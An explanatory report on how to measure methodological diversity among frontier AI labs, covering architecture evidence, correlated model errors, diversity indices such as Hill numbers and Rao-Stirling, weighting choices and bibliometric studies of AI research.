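# Measuring methodological diversity across frontier AI labs

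## What would count as methodological diversity among frontier AI labs

Methodological diversity among frontier AI labs is the degree to which the companies building the most capable AI systems build them in different ways. It includes differences in model design, training data, training procedures, and the research companies fund in the hope of finding better methods. Most of this work is private, so outsiders have to infer it from publications, patents, technical reports, the behavior of finished models and, in some cases, the model files themselves.

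### Who the labs are

A frontier lab is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) also defines the frontier by capability, with no fixed threshold for model size or computing power, so a company can stop being a frontier lab if its models don't improve as others do.

For late 2026, a reasonable working list of frontier labs comes from *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the industry. It estimates the computing capacity of five top developers: OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta Superintelligence Labs and SpaceXAI (previously xAI). Their capacity varies widely. At the end of 2025, OpenAI had access to the equivalent of about 1.74 million Nvidia H100 chips and SpaceXAI about 615,000.

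Other lists of frontier labs differ. Rolfes (2026), in *Ranking the AI Giants*, picked a "Frontier Five" for investors in private companies: Databricks, Anthropic, xAI, OpenAI and Safe Superintelligence. Google and Meta are missing, presumably because anyone can already buy their shares. Epoch's five all belong to American companies. The strongest Chinese developers mostly release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and inspect. On the index of hacking ability in Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*, the best open-weight model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese company Z.ai, matches the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Whether that counts as "near" the frontier is a judgement call, and it matters especially here because the companies slightly behind are the ones whose designs outsiders can read.

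### Where two labs could differ

Labs can differ first in architecture, meaning what a neural network's layers compute and how they connect. Most leading models are transformers, a design built around "attention", a mechanism that lets the model pick out which parts of its input are relevant to which others, but transformers can themselves differ considerably. In the traditional version, every token (a word or piece of a word) attends to all the tokens before it, so the computation grows with the square of the prompt's length. Epoch AI notes that the open-weight models Kimi K3 and Qwen3.5 use three "linear" attention layers, which need less computation, for each traditional one, cutting the squared part of the computation by a factor of four. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models have layers that attend only to a fixed window of preceding text.

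Developers collect text, images and other training data from across the internet, remove duplicates and unwanted material, and decide how much of each kind to keep. In pretraining, the first large-scale training on this data, the model learns general patterns. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts, pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips.

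Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. They may train it further on chosen examples (fine-tuning), or reward it for outputs that people prefer or that a program verifies as correct, such as answers to mathematics problems (reinforcement learning). The *International AI Safety Report* attributes a growing share of recent capability gains to post-training and to extra computation at the time of use. A comparison that covers only architecture and pretraining therefore leaves out more than it would have a few years ago.

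Even if two companies have separate teams, data and code, one company's model could inherit behaviors from the other's through distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. Distillation can be very cheap. Some researchers have fine-tuned highly capable models on as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model.

Methodological diversity also includes research that never reaches a product. Epoch AI estimates that most of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to research and experiments rather than the final training runs of its models, and it sees the same pattern at other labs. Two labs could sell nearly identical models while working on quite different successors, and a comparison of released models would miss that difference.

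### Four kinds of diversity

People who say that AI labs are all alike, or that they are not, may have any of four things in mind.

Methodological diversity is how much labs differ in the way they build AI, whereas topic diversity is how much they differ in what they study. *A narrowing of AI research?* (Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos, 2022) starts from a question about rival technologies for the same purpose, such as petrol and electric cars, but explicitly measures the spread of topics in research papers. The two kinds of diversity are related but distinct, since one lab can use the same method for its research on vision, robotics and medicine, and two labs can use incompatible methods on the same problem.

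Diversity of model behaviour is variation in the outputs and errors of the finished systems. Diversity of companies is the number of separate firms and how evenly the field is divided among them. Company diversity is the easiest kind to count, but it is a poor guide to the other kinds.

Models from different companies, with different designs, can still behave alike and make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 open-weight models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, looking only at cases where two models were both wrong. On average, the two models gave the same wrong answer 42.3% of the time, compared with the 12.7% expected from random guessing among the wrong options. Sharing a base architecture raised the rate by about 8 percentage points and sharing a developer by about 7, so most of the gap over chance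 must have some other explanation. The architectures were mostly variants of the transformer, so the result may not hold for radically different designs.

Willison (2024) quotes an OpenAI engineer who said that almost any sufficiently large model, trained on the same dataset for long enough, ends up behaving the same way, whatever its architecture. This is an impression from practice, and it dates from before reinforcement learning became such a large part of training. If it is even roughly right, similar behaviour is a sign of similar data but weak evidence about the rest of the method.

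### What an outsider can look at

Outside evidence comes in four kinds, and each bears on different stages.

| Evidence | Where it helps most | Where it falls short |
|---|---|---|
| Papers and patents | Research bets | Labs choose what to publish, and many published ideas never reach a model |
| Disclosed designs, in technical reports and model documentation | Architecture, sometimes data and training | The leading closed labs disclose little |
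| Model outputs | The combined effect of data, pretraining and post-training | A resemblance could come from any of these stages |
| Downloadable weights | Exact architecture and the network's internal workings | Most of the strongest models are closed |

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 yes-or-no questions and found that the models' errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. Some of this correlation comes from the measure itself, because each error is a distance from the same outcome, so even unrelated forecasts would show some correlation. The paper gives three possible explanations for the rest: overlapping training data, similar post-training on human feedback, and shared properties of transformers. These involve three different stages of model development, and the correlation between outputs alone doesn't show which of them contributed.

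Sometimes an output does point to a single stage. In September 2026 Jason Li of Epoch AI timed how long OpenAI's and Anthropic's models took to begin a reply as the prompt grew from 50,000 tokens to 850,000 or 900,000. He fitted the curve

T(x) = α + βx + γx²

where x is the prompt's length in millions of tokens and T the delay in seconds. Traditional attention should show up as a positive γ, because its cost grows with the square of the length. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra and GPT-5.6 Sol, γ came out at 8.0 and 10.4. For Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 it was −0.2, statistically indistinguishable from zero. In practical terms, another 10,000 tokens cost Sonnet about 0.13 seconds whether the prompt was already 100,000 tokens long or a million, while for Terra the added delay tripled, from 0.07 to 0.22 seconds.

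Li thinks the two companies made very different architectural choices. The data fit that well for Sonnet, but the timings for Claude Opus 5 were noisier and leave the question open. The delay also includes queueing and network time, so some of the pattern could in principle come from how a company serves its models. Still, Li inferred this difference in method between two closed labs without either of them disclosing it.

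### Why anyone measures this

The usual worry is a monoculture, a term from farming, where one blight can destroy the whole harvest if every field grows the same variety. If every lab builds on the same method, a flaw in it appears in every product at once, and users have no alternative to switch to. Jon Kleinberg and Manish Raghavan formalised this idea in 2021. As *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) summarises their result, a shared scoring rule can look like the best choice to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off, because the failures coincide.

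Klinger and colleagues add that a varied field has more ideas to recombine and is more likely to offer something for users whom the dominant method serves badly. They also worry about lock-in. Chips designed for video games happened to suit deep learning, the training of many-layered neural networks. That attracted investment and then better infrastructure, and rival approaches fell further behind, only partly because they were worse. However, according to the OECD's *Is there a narrowing of AI research?*, an essay on the same study, concentration may simply be efficient, since it spares researchers many dead ends.

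A more direct case for sameness comes from concern about safety. Researchers who study the inner workings of neural networks have one broad family of designs to learn. If every lab used a different one, they would have to start over for each. Fewer designs also mean fewer separate chances for something to go badly wrong.

Whether methodological diversity is desirable depends on what kind of failure one fears. Suppose there are four labs, and any given design has a 10% chance of having a serious hidden flaw. If all four labs share one design, there is a 10% chance that all of them fail and a 90% chance that none does. If they use four unrelated designs, the chance that all fail drops to 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000, but the chance that at least one fails rises to 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%. The expected number of failures is 0.4 in both cases. A hospital that can change suppliers wants the labs to differ,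 while someone who thinks a single uncontrolled system could do irreversible damage has reason to prefer that they share a design.

Real labs fall somewhere between these two cases, and the 10% may change. A design that everyone uses gets more scrutiny, which could lower its risk. Similarly, Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, note that when one algorithm makes all the hiring decisions, it may be easier to trace a bias to its source and remove it. They also find the familiar objections to monoculture weaker than they look, a more relaxed view than Raghavan held in 2021. With a fixed number of jobs, for instance, the same number of applicants go without one whether or not employers share an algorithm. They take more seriously the objection that several different algorithms together hold more information than any one of them. These arguments concern the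 use of a single algorithm, so they apply more readily to the behaviour of AI models than to the methods behind them.

The question also matters in practice because some people want to merge the labs. In *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, the policy researcher Miles Brundage describes a "CERN for AI" that would pool the resources of many countries and companies in one civilian project. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* includes a draft treaty under which member countries would ban frontier training outside the project, which would hire one or more companies to do the development. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people can.) Such a merger would lose little variety of method if the labs already work in much the same way, but otherwise the choice of contractor would also determine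 which methods remain in use.

Variety of method is only part of what would be lost in a merger. Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) lists reduced innovation among the possible effects, but it tentatively opposes centralising mainly because of the concentration of power. One reason is that fewer outsiders would have both the expertise and the motive to expose malpractice. That loss comes from having fewer companies, and it would be just as large if they all used identical methods.

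### Fixing the question

Nobody can say whether the labs are all doing the same thing without first specifying which labs to compare, at which stage, on what date and against what baseline.

The choice of labs alone can decide the result. Without the Chinese open-weight developers, which provide a range of documented attention designs to compare, most of the architecture column is guesswork. The stage matters because labs may agree at one and differ at another, as the timing results and the shared wrong answers suggest. Dates matter because methods change between releases. When Epoch AI repeated its timing test on later OpenAI models, the squared term for GPT-6.1 Sol was 59% lower than for GPT-6 Sol. The curve still bends upward, so the label "quadratic" would still apply, but a survey that had recorded the size of the effect from the earlier model would be out of date.

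Measures of diversity need a baseline, which is easy to forget. An agreement rate of 42%, for example, is more than three times the 12.7% expected by chance. Today's labs look alike compared with the range of methods in AI's history, when hand-written logical rules competed with learning from data, but they differ from one another in ways that affect speed and price. Comparison with an earlier date can show convergence, a fall over time in the measured differences. Convergence doesn't necessarily mean copying, because labs that buy similar chips and pursue the same test scores could arrive at similar methods independently. Any single figure for diversity has to combine how many kinds of method there are, how evenly the labs are spread across them and how different the kinds are, so two people with the same facts can report different numbers.

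## Choosing and calculating a diversity index

A diversity index summarizes a list of methods, and the share of effort behind each, as a single number. Most of these indices come from ecology, where the list is of species and the shares are their proportions in a habitat. Economists use some of the same formulas to measure market concentration. Two indices can easily rank the diversity of two fields in opposite orders, so the choice of index needs as much thought as the data.

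### Variety, balance and disparity

In *A General Framework for Analysing Diversity in Science, Technology and Society*, Stirling (2007) found that disciplines from conservation to energy policy use the word "diversity" to refer to the same three properties: the number of kinds (variety), the evenness of their shares (balance) and the differences between them (disparity). Increasing any one of these increases diversity if the other two stay the same.

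An index that leaves out variety, balance or disparity can be badly misleading. An electricity grid that runs on equal parts of lignite, brown coal, oil and gas has more kinds of fuel than one that runs on equal parts of coal, nuclear and renewables, but Stirling considers it less diverse because its fuels are so alike. Measuring only disparity also fails, because a grid that gets 90% of its power from one of three very different sources is arguably less diverse than one that draws equally on three more similar sources.

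As a made-up example, suppose the frontier AI labs together put 80% of their effort into approach A (transformers with traditional attention), 15% into approach B (transformers with mostly linear attention) and 5% into approach C (something other than a transformer). On a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (wholly different), the distance between A and B is 0.2, and C is at distance 1 from both. How many approaches does this field effectively have?

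### Counts, concentration and entropy

By a simple count, there are three approaches. But counting gives an approach with one small team the same weight as an approach with most of the world's AI chips.

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), which US regulators use to judge market concentration, is the sum of the squared shares:

HHI = Σ pᵢ² = 0.8² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.665

Here pᵢ is the share of approach i. The HHI is the probability that two randomly chosen units of effort, say two hours of chip time, go to the same approach. Since a higher HHI means less diversity, many people instead report the Gini-Simpson index, 1 − HHI, which is 0.335 in the example.

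Shannon entropy comes from information theory. It measures how uncertain one would be about which approach a random unit of effort belongs to:

H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ = 0.1785 + 0.2846 + 0.1498 ≈ 0.613

The scores 0.335 and 0.613 don't mean much by themselves. Jost argues in *Entropy and diversity* that figures like these are diversities only once converted into effective numbers. An effective number is how many equally common, wholly different kinds would give the same score. If a field with 20 equally common, unrelated methods loses half of them, its Gini-Simpson index falls only from 0.95 to 0.90, which seems trivial, while its effective number falls from 20 to 10. In the example, e^H converts the Shannon entropy of 0.613 to 1.85, and 1/HHI converts the Gini-Simpson index of 0.335 to 1.50.

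These figures all belong to one family, the Hill numbers:

D(q) = (Σ pᵢ^q)^(1/(1−q))

The analyst chooses q, the "order", which sets how much weight rare kinds get. At q = 0 the formula gives the plain count, 3. At q = 1 the formula is undefined, but it approaches e^H, or 1.85, as q gets close to 1. At q = 2 it gives 1/HHI, or 1.50, and as q grows without limit it approaches one divided by the largest share, or 1.25. The result falls as q rises because the small approaches contribute less. C supplies a third of the count at q = 0, about a quarter of the entropy at q = 1, and less than half a percent of the HHI at q = 2.

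No single value of q is correct, and the choice can change the result. In *Measuring diversity*, Leinster and Cobbold describe a Caribbean reef that had three fewer coral species in 2005 than in 1996 but, for any q of 1 or more, had gained two to three effective species because the remaining corals were more evenly mixed. For at least 53 of 120 pairs of seabed sites off Norway, which site ranked as more diverse depended on q. Leinster and Cobbold therefore recommend plotting D against q and publishing the whole curve. For AI labs, a low q suits someone who wants to know whether unusual research still exists, and a high q suits someone concerned about what most of the field depends on.

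### Adding the distances

Everything so far treats A and B as unrelated. The Rao-Stirling index weights each pair of approaches by the distance between them:

R = Σ dᵢⱼ pᵢ pⱼ, over all pairs of different approaches

A and B contribute 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.024, A and C contribute 0.04, and B and C contribute 0.0075. These add up to 0.0715, which is the result under Stirling's own version. Other researchers count each pair in both directions and get 0.143, which is the average distance between two random units of effort. Published values can therefore differ by a factor of two for the same data.

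*Can technology life-cycles be indicated by diversity in patent classifications* points out that the doubled version equals the Gini-Simpson index when every distance is 1. In its study of solar-cell patents, the distances made the index fluctuate less but didn't change the pattern, so the Gini-Simpson index would have worked just as well. The distances matter more in the AI example, where they cut the score from 0.335 to 0.143.

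Leinster and Cobbold turn this into an effective number. They work with similarities, zᵢⱼ, which here are 1 minus the distances, so A and B are 0.8 similar:

D(q) = (Σ pᵢ (Zp)ᵢ^(q−1))^(1/(1−q)), where (Zp)ᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ pⱼ

The quantity (Zp)ᵢ is how ordinary approach i is, meaning its average similarity to everything in the field, itself included. For A it is 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.15 = 0.92. For B it is 0.15 + 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.79, even though B's own share is only 15%, because most of the field is doing something similar. For C it is 0.05. At q = 2, one averages these using the shares as weights and takes the reciprocal:

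D(2) = 1 / (0.8 × 0.92 + 0.15 × 0.79 + 0.05 × 0.05) = 1 / 0.857 ≈ 1.17

This always equals 1/(1 − R), with R in its doubled form. The value of 1.17 would fall to 1.10 if A and B were identical and rise to 1.50 if they were unrelated. Taking similarity into account can lower an effective number but never raise it. *Assessing the Geographic Diversity of AI's Platial Representations in Image Generation* (2026), which applies the same formula to AI-generated pictures, incorrectly states the reverse.

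### Weitzman's measure and the Vendi score

Weitzman (1992), in *On Diversity*, proposed a measure built from distances alone. For a set S of methods, it is

V(S) = max over i of [V(S without i) + d(i, S without i)]

where the last term is the distance from method i to its closest relative among the rest. The calculation removes one method at a time until a single one is left, which has a fixed starting value. In the example, removing A adds 0.2, its distance to B. B and C are then 1 apart, so the total is 1.2 plus the starting value. One can picture the result as the total branch length of a family tree.

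Weitzman's measure does not depend on shares. It is 1.2 whether the effort is split 80/15/5 or 98/1/1, and losing A, which has most of the field's effort, would lower it by only 0.2, while losing C would lower it by 1. *What to Preserve* (Weitzman, 1993) applied the measure to the world's 15 species of crane. A small improvement in the survival chances of the sandhill crane, the safest species, added more than twice as much expected diversity as the same improvement for the highly endangered whooping crane, because the whooping crane has several close relatives and the sandhill has none. The measure is useful for finding out which methods still exist somewhere, but not what most AI products rely on.

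The Vendi score, introduced by Friedman and Dieng (2022), in *The Vendi Score*, starts from individual items instead of categories. The items could be design documents or model answers. One rates the similarity of every pair, puts the ratings in an n × n table, divides by n and finds the table's eigenvalues, λᵢ. Roughly, these are the shares of the total variation that lie along independent directions. The score is e^H with eigenvalues in place of shares:

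Vendi = exp(−Σ λᵢ ln λᵢ)

The score runs from 1, when all items are identical, to n, when they are all completely different. If A, B and C were unrelated, the eigenvalues would equal the shares and the score would be 1.85. With the actual distances, the eigenvalues are about 0.902, 0.050 and 0.048, and the score is 1.47.

Leinster and Cobbold's formula gives 1.29 at the corresponding order, q = 1. *Cousins Of The Vendi Score* (2023) extends the Vendi score to other orders, and the reason for the gap is easiest to see at q = 2. At that order, the Vendi calculation squares each similarity before averaging, so a similarity of 0.8 counts as 0.64 and the score is 1.22 instead of 1.17. The two effective numbers are therefore not interchangeable, even though both account for similarity and use the same shares and distances.

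The Vendi score's main advantage is that it doesn't require sorting the items into kinds first, and researchers have used it to pick varied groups of models. According to *Measuring Data Diversity with Embeddings* (2026), the amount of computation generally grows with the cube of the number of items, although Friedman and Dieng describe a shortcut for items that already have a compact numerical representation. The similarities also have to be mathematically consistent. If someone rates X and Y as 0.9 similar, Y and Z as 0.9 similar, and X and Z as wholly different, the similarity matrix has a negative eigenvalue and the score is undefined. Hand-coded comparisons of lab methods could easily be inconsistent in this way, so Leinster and Cobbold's formula is the safer choice for a short list of methods with known shares.

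The choice of index matters even for simple comparisons. The table compares the 80/15/5 field with one where half the effort goes to A, half to B and none to C.

| Measure | 80/15/5 | 50/50/0 | More diverse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count | 3 | 2 | 80/15/5 |
| Entropy, as an effective number | 1.85 | 2.00 | 50/50/0 |
| Herfindahl, as an effective number | 1.50 | 2.00 | 50/50/0 |
| Leinster-Cobbold, q = 2 | 1.17 | 1.11 | 80/15/5 |
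| Vendi | 1.47 | 1.38 | 80/15/5 |
| Weitzman, without the starting value | 1.2 | 0.2 | 80/15/5 |

Stirling didn't expect any formula to settle such disagreements. He put adjustable exponents on the distances and shares in his index so that people could see how much the result depends on each. Leydesdorff (2018), in *Diversity and interdisciplinarity*, objects that the Rao-Stirling index still leaves open how to combine variety with balance, and would measure the three properties separately. For the example, one could report three approaches, an average distance of 0.73 between them, and a Gini coefficient of 0.5. The Gini coefficient, often used for incomes, measures inequality, with 0 meaning equal shares. It is a different measure from the Gini-Simpson index. Fields are harder to rank with three numbers than with one, but the separate numbers show why two fields differ in diversity.

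### Diversity within labs and between them

An index for the whole field can't show whether the labs differ from each other. Suppose two labs of equal size each split their work evenly between the same two unrelated methods. The field's effective number of methods is 2. If each lab instead specialises in a different one of the two, the effective number is still 2, although the labs have no methods in common.

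To tell these cases apart, one calculates each lab's entropy, averages the entropies using the labs' weights, and converts the average into an effective number, which measures diversity within labs. Dividing the field's effective number by this number gives the diversity between labs. It ranges from 1, when all labs have the same mix of methods, to the number of labs, when the labs have equal weights and share no methods.

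| | Field total | Within labs | Between labs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both labs split evenly over two methods | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Each lab uses a different method | 2 | 1 | 2 |

In practice the labs will fall in between. Suppose one lab works only on A, and another of the same size divides its effort 60/30/10 over A, B and C. Together they make up the 80/15/5 field, which has a total diversity of 1.85. The diversity within labs is 1.57 and the diversity between them is 1.18, so most of the field's variety comes from the second lab's mixed portfolio.

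Labs can converge without changing the field's total diversity. If two specialised labs each take up half of the other's work, the total stays the same while the diversity between them falls from 2 to 1. Something like this may be happening in published AI research, where Klinger and colleagues found signs of organisations broadening their work while the diversity of the field as a whole stagnated.

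*How to partition diversity* (2014) builds on Leinster and Cobbold's measure so that the split can also take similarity into account. In the second row of the table, two labs that specialise, one in A and the other in B, count as completely different. When similarity is included, the whole field has an effective number of only 1.11 at q = 2, because A and B are only 0.2 apart, and the labs can't differ by more than that.

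### How finely to classify methods

The score depends on how methods are classified. If A and B are combined into a single "transformer" category, the example becomes a 95/5 split, and 1/HHI falls from 1.50 to 1.10. If an analyst instead divides A into two variants, each with 40% of the total effort, 1/HHI rises from 1.50 to 2.90. The score changes in both cases even though no lab has changed what it does. The maximum possible score also depends on the classification, since, as *Diversity and its decomposition into variety, balance and disparity* notes, variety can't exceed the number of types in it.

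Including distances between categories largely fixes this. If the two variants of A are 0.05 apart and keep A's distances to the other categories, the Leinster-Cobbold number rises only from 1.17 to 1.19. Leinster and Cobbold give a similar example, in which biologists reclassify a species making up 60% of a population as two equally common species. At q = ∞, the reclassification doubles the effective number from 1.67 to 3.33 if the new species are treated as unrelated, but barely changes it if their similarity is 0.9. This protection depends on how well the distances are chosen. If an analyst splits a category and sets the distance between the halves to 1, the original problem returns.

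### Where the distances come from

Accounting for similarity between species can change which of two communities is more diverse. Leinster and Cobbold used counts of six butterfly species from the canopy and understorey of an Ecuadorian rainforest. If all species are treated as unrelated, the effective numbers at q = 2 are 3.68 for the canopy and 3.21 for the understorey. But 72% of the canopy butterflies belong to one genus. If species in the same genus are given a similarity of 0.5, the canopy falls to 2.43 and the understorey only to 2.84, making the understorey more diverse. Leinster and Cobbold admit that 0.5 is arbitrary, but argue that ignoring similarity is also a choice, equivalent to setting the similarity between different species to 0.

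For AI methods, one could code each approach on a list of design features and measure how much the codes differ. Suppose A and B differ on one feature out of five, and C differs from both on all five. The share of features that differ gives the distances in the example, 0.2 between A and B and 1 between C and either of them. Stirling prefers the straight-line (Euclidean) distance between points in a space of features. If this is scaled so that the maximum is still 1, the distance between A and B is √(1/5), or about 0.45.

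That small technical change reverses the comparison between the two fields from earlier:

| Distance between A and B | 80/15/5 | 50/50/0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (share of features that differ) | 1.17 | 1.11 |
| 0.45 (Euclidean) | 1.25 | 1.29 |

Both rows use the Leinster-Cobbold formula at q = 2, with the same coding of the same designs and the same shares of effort. Anyone who reports that the labs have become more or less diverse should check the result with more than one type of distance.

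The choice of features matters at least as much. Leinster and Cobbold mention strains of a malaria parasite that look almost identical across the whole genome but can differ greatly in the small part that determines how the immune system recognises them. Similarly, A and B may look nearly the same when their complete designs are compared, but they differ in their attention layers, which matter most to someone interested in the cost of long prompts. Rios-Sialer (2026) argues in *The Homogenization Problem in LLMs* that diversity only means something in a given context, so somebody has to decide which differences count.

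Researchers also have to choose the ends of the distance scale. C is at distance 1 because it is the most different approach on the list. If the list also included the hand-written logical rules of early AI, C might look much closer to A. If this halved every distance in the example, the effective number would drop from 1.17 to 1.08. Scores from studies that use different scales therefore aren't comparable.

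### How much each lab should count

An index that gives every lab the same weight describes how many labs take each approach, while one that weights labs by their computing power describes where the resources go. The two indices can move in opposite directions.

In a hypothetical field of five labs, one has 60% of the computing power and the other four have 10% each. In the first year, the big lab uses method B and the four small labs use method A. In the second year, the big lab switches to A and two of the small labs switch to B. The effective numbers below are 1/HHI.

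| Weighting | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Every lab equal | 1.47 | 1.92 |
| By computing power | 1.92 | 1.47 |

An analyst who weights labs equally and one who weights them by computing power could reach opposite conclusions, one reporting growing diversity and the other convergence, and both be right about what they measured. Equal weights are suitable for estimating how many independent teams might notice a flaw in the dominant method. Weighting by computing power is better for studying which methods get the resources to succeed, though a company's total also includes chips used only to serve customers.

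Labs differ enough in computing capacity for the choice of weights to matter. OpenAI had nearly three times SpaceXAI's capacity at the end of 2025. If the two used wholly different methods, their effective number would be 2 with equal weights and 1.63 with capacity weights.

### Correcting for sample size

Small samples make a lab look less diverse than it is. If a lab's research follows the 80/15/5 split, a random sample of 20 of its papers has a 36% chance of containing nothing on C. With 200 papers, the chance is practically zero. A big lab can therefore score higher than a small one just because it publishes more. The usual remedy is to draw many samples of the same size from each lab and average the results. Klinger and colleagues drew samples of 1,000 papers to compare research with and without company involvement.

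Equal samples make a comparison fair but still understate the diversity of both sides. A simple correction for the HHI is to replace each pᵢ² with nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / (n(n − 1)), where nᵢ of the n papers are about approach i. For a sample of 16, 3 and 1 papers, this lowers the HHI from 0.665 to 0.647 and raises the effective number from 1.50 to 1.54. A count has no equally simple correction, because the sample can't show how many approaches it missed. For the Vendi score, Friedman and Dieng cite a proof that the error in the underlying entropy shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, so halving it takes four times as many items.

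These corrections apply to samples of papers or model answers. They don't help with the small number of frontier labs, because those labs are not a sample from a larger population. If four of five equally weighted labs use A and one uses B, the effective number rises from 1.47 to 1.92 when one lab switches from A to B.

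## Measuring overlap in published research

To calculate a diversity index for AI labs, an analyst needs to know what each lab works on and how it divides its effort. A lab's published papers are a rough guide to both. Studies of published papers suggest that AI research stopped broadening around 2017 and that computer science as a whole has narrowed. However, most of these studies cover entire fields and count topics instead of methods, so they are only indirect evidence on whether the leading labs build AI in the same way.

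### From papers to a comparison of labs

The analyst first chooses a corpus, the collection of papers to count. Klinger and colleagues downloaded all 1.84 million papers posted by August 2020 on arXiv, a server where researchers share papers before peer review. The four subject categories that are clearly about AI held just under 89,000 papers. To catch AI research filed elsewhere, the team identified terms that were unusually common in those four categories and added papers from other categories that used many of those terms.

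A corpus of only conference papers is peer-reviewed, but it leaves out much of what frontier labs release. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and colleagues, 2025) notes that labs such as OpenAI and Mistral publish mostly through their own channels.

The next step is to match authors to labs. Klinger and colleagues took each author's institution from a large database of papers and looked it up in a public register of research organisations. This didn't work for two of the most important labs, because the database listed DeepMind's papers under Google and the register didn't include OpenAI. The team had to collect both labs' papers from their websites. Joint work is another complication, since 60% of the papers with a company author also had a university author.

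The analyst then reduces each paper to topics or named methods. A topic model finds topics automatically by grouping words that tend to occur in the same abstracts. It then describes each paper as a mixture of topics, such as 60% one and 40% another. Because the analyst doesn't choose the topics in advance, some are useless. Klinger and colleagues discarded 193 of their model's 750 topics, mostly stock academic phrases and word groups too short to interpret.

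Averaging the topic mixtures of a lab's papers gives the lab's topic shares. One can then use these shares to calculate any of the indices in the previous section, with samples of the same size for every lab.

A score for each lab still doesn't show whether two labs work on the same things. For that, one compares their topic shares directly, as in this invented example:

| Topic | Lab X | Lab Y | Smaller of the two |
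|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Reinforcement learning | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| Interpretability | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Robotics | 0% | 40% | 0% |

The last column adds up to an overlap of 60%. A common alternative is the Jensen-Shannon distance, which compares each lab's shares, xᵢ and yᵢ, with the average of the two, mᵢ:

JS = √(½ Σ xᵢ log₂(xᵢ/mᵢ) + ½ Σ yᵢ log₂(yᵢ/mᵢ))

The distance between two labs' topic shares is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the labs have no topic in common. For labs X and Y it is 0.51.

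A second way to compare labs is by the references they share, since labs that build on the same earlier work should cite the same papers. If lab X cites 1,000 different papers, lab Y cites 800, and 300 are on both lists, the labs share 300 of the 1,500 papers that either one cites, or 20%.

Some overlap between labs is inevitable because almost everyone in a field cites the same few famous papers, so a figure like 20% needs a baseline. One way to get one is to split a single lab's papers into two random halves and compare them the same way. If halves of a similar size share only 25% of their references, then two labs that share 20% are almost as similar as two halves of the same lab's work.

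The studies described below measure the breadth of a field, or of companies' work as a group, but do not compare pairs of frontier labs.

### AI research up to 2020

Klinger and colleagues tracked the diversity of AI research with three kinds of index, each calculated in three ways: balance (the Herfindahl index or entropy), Rao-Stirling and Weitzman's measure. On the balance and Rao-Stirling indices, diversity rose strongly after 2012, as deep learning took off, and stagnated from 2017. Weitzman's measure, which ignores how much work each topic gets, rose and levelled off earlier.

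The pattern mostly held when the team used a different topic model, a different way of finding AI papers, and a sample with 1,000 papers from each year. The team rescaled each series by its own average and spread, so the charts show when diversity rose but not by how much.

The team compared companies with everyone else by drawing 1,000 papers with a company author and 1,000 without, all from after 2015, and repeating this 30 times. Company research was less diverse on average by all nine calculations. Companies published relatively more on language, computer vision, recommendation systems and computing hardware, and less on health and ethics. But "companies" here means firms of every kind, and the 15 that published most included Bosch and Siemens.

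The evidence is weaker when each organisation is treated separately. The team used a regression to estimate how an organisation's diversity depends on whether it is a company, how many papers it published and the year. The data covered 2018 to 2020 and included 188 organisations with at least 75 AI papers each. The team ran each of the nine calculations with and without a separate term for every organisation, giving 18 versions.

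Every coefficient in the published table has at least one star, the usual mark of statistical significance, even those plainly indistinguishable from zero. The t-values are a better guide. A t-value is the estimate divided by its standard error, and by convention it should be above 1.96 or below −1.96 to conclude that there is an effect. Only 5 of the 18 company coefficients pass this test. All five are negative, meaning that companies are narrower, but they all come from the third of the three ways of calculating each index, so the result depends heavily on which method is used.

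Even 5 out of 18 may be too high. An organisation is normally a company in all three years or in none, so a separate term for each organisation absorbs any difference between companies and universities. A regression with these terms can't estimate the company effect without a further assumption. In the nine versions without organisation terms, two company coefficients pass.

By contrast, the number of papers has a clear positive effect in every version. The evidence that organisations were broadening their work over time, mentioned in the previous section, is weak because the coefficient for the year passes the test in only 2 of 18 versions.

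Google and Microsoft were among the narrowest organisations, as were MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley. The margins of error are wide, but this suggests that narrowness may have as much to do with being a large, prestigious AI centre as with being a company.

All of this is history. The data end in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT and before either Anthropic or xAI existed.

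### Keyword concentration

In *Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion*, Lu, Bao and colleagues (2026) analyzed 7.18 million computer science papers published from 1990 to 2025. They picked out the ten most distinctive keywords in each abstract, meaning words that are frequent in that abstract but rare in others. For each year, they counted how many papers had each keyword and calculated the Gini coefficient of the counts. The coefficient stayed flat until 2017, when researchers at Google introduced the transformer, and then rose from 0.26 to 0.33 within eight years. Lu and colleagues conclude that attention has narrowed sharply.

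Their interpretation may be right, but a Gini coefficient can't establish it. The coefficient measures only how unequal the counts are, and Lu and colleagues include only keywords that appear at least once that year. Suppose a field has four equally common keywords and then gains four rare ones:

| | Papers per keyword | Gini | Effective number of keywords |
|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 10, 10, 10, 10 | 0 | 4 |
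| Second year | 10, 10, 10, 10, 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.41 | 4.8 |

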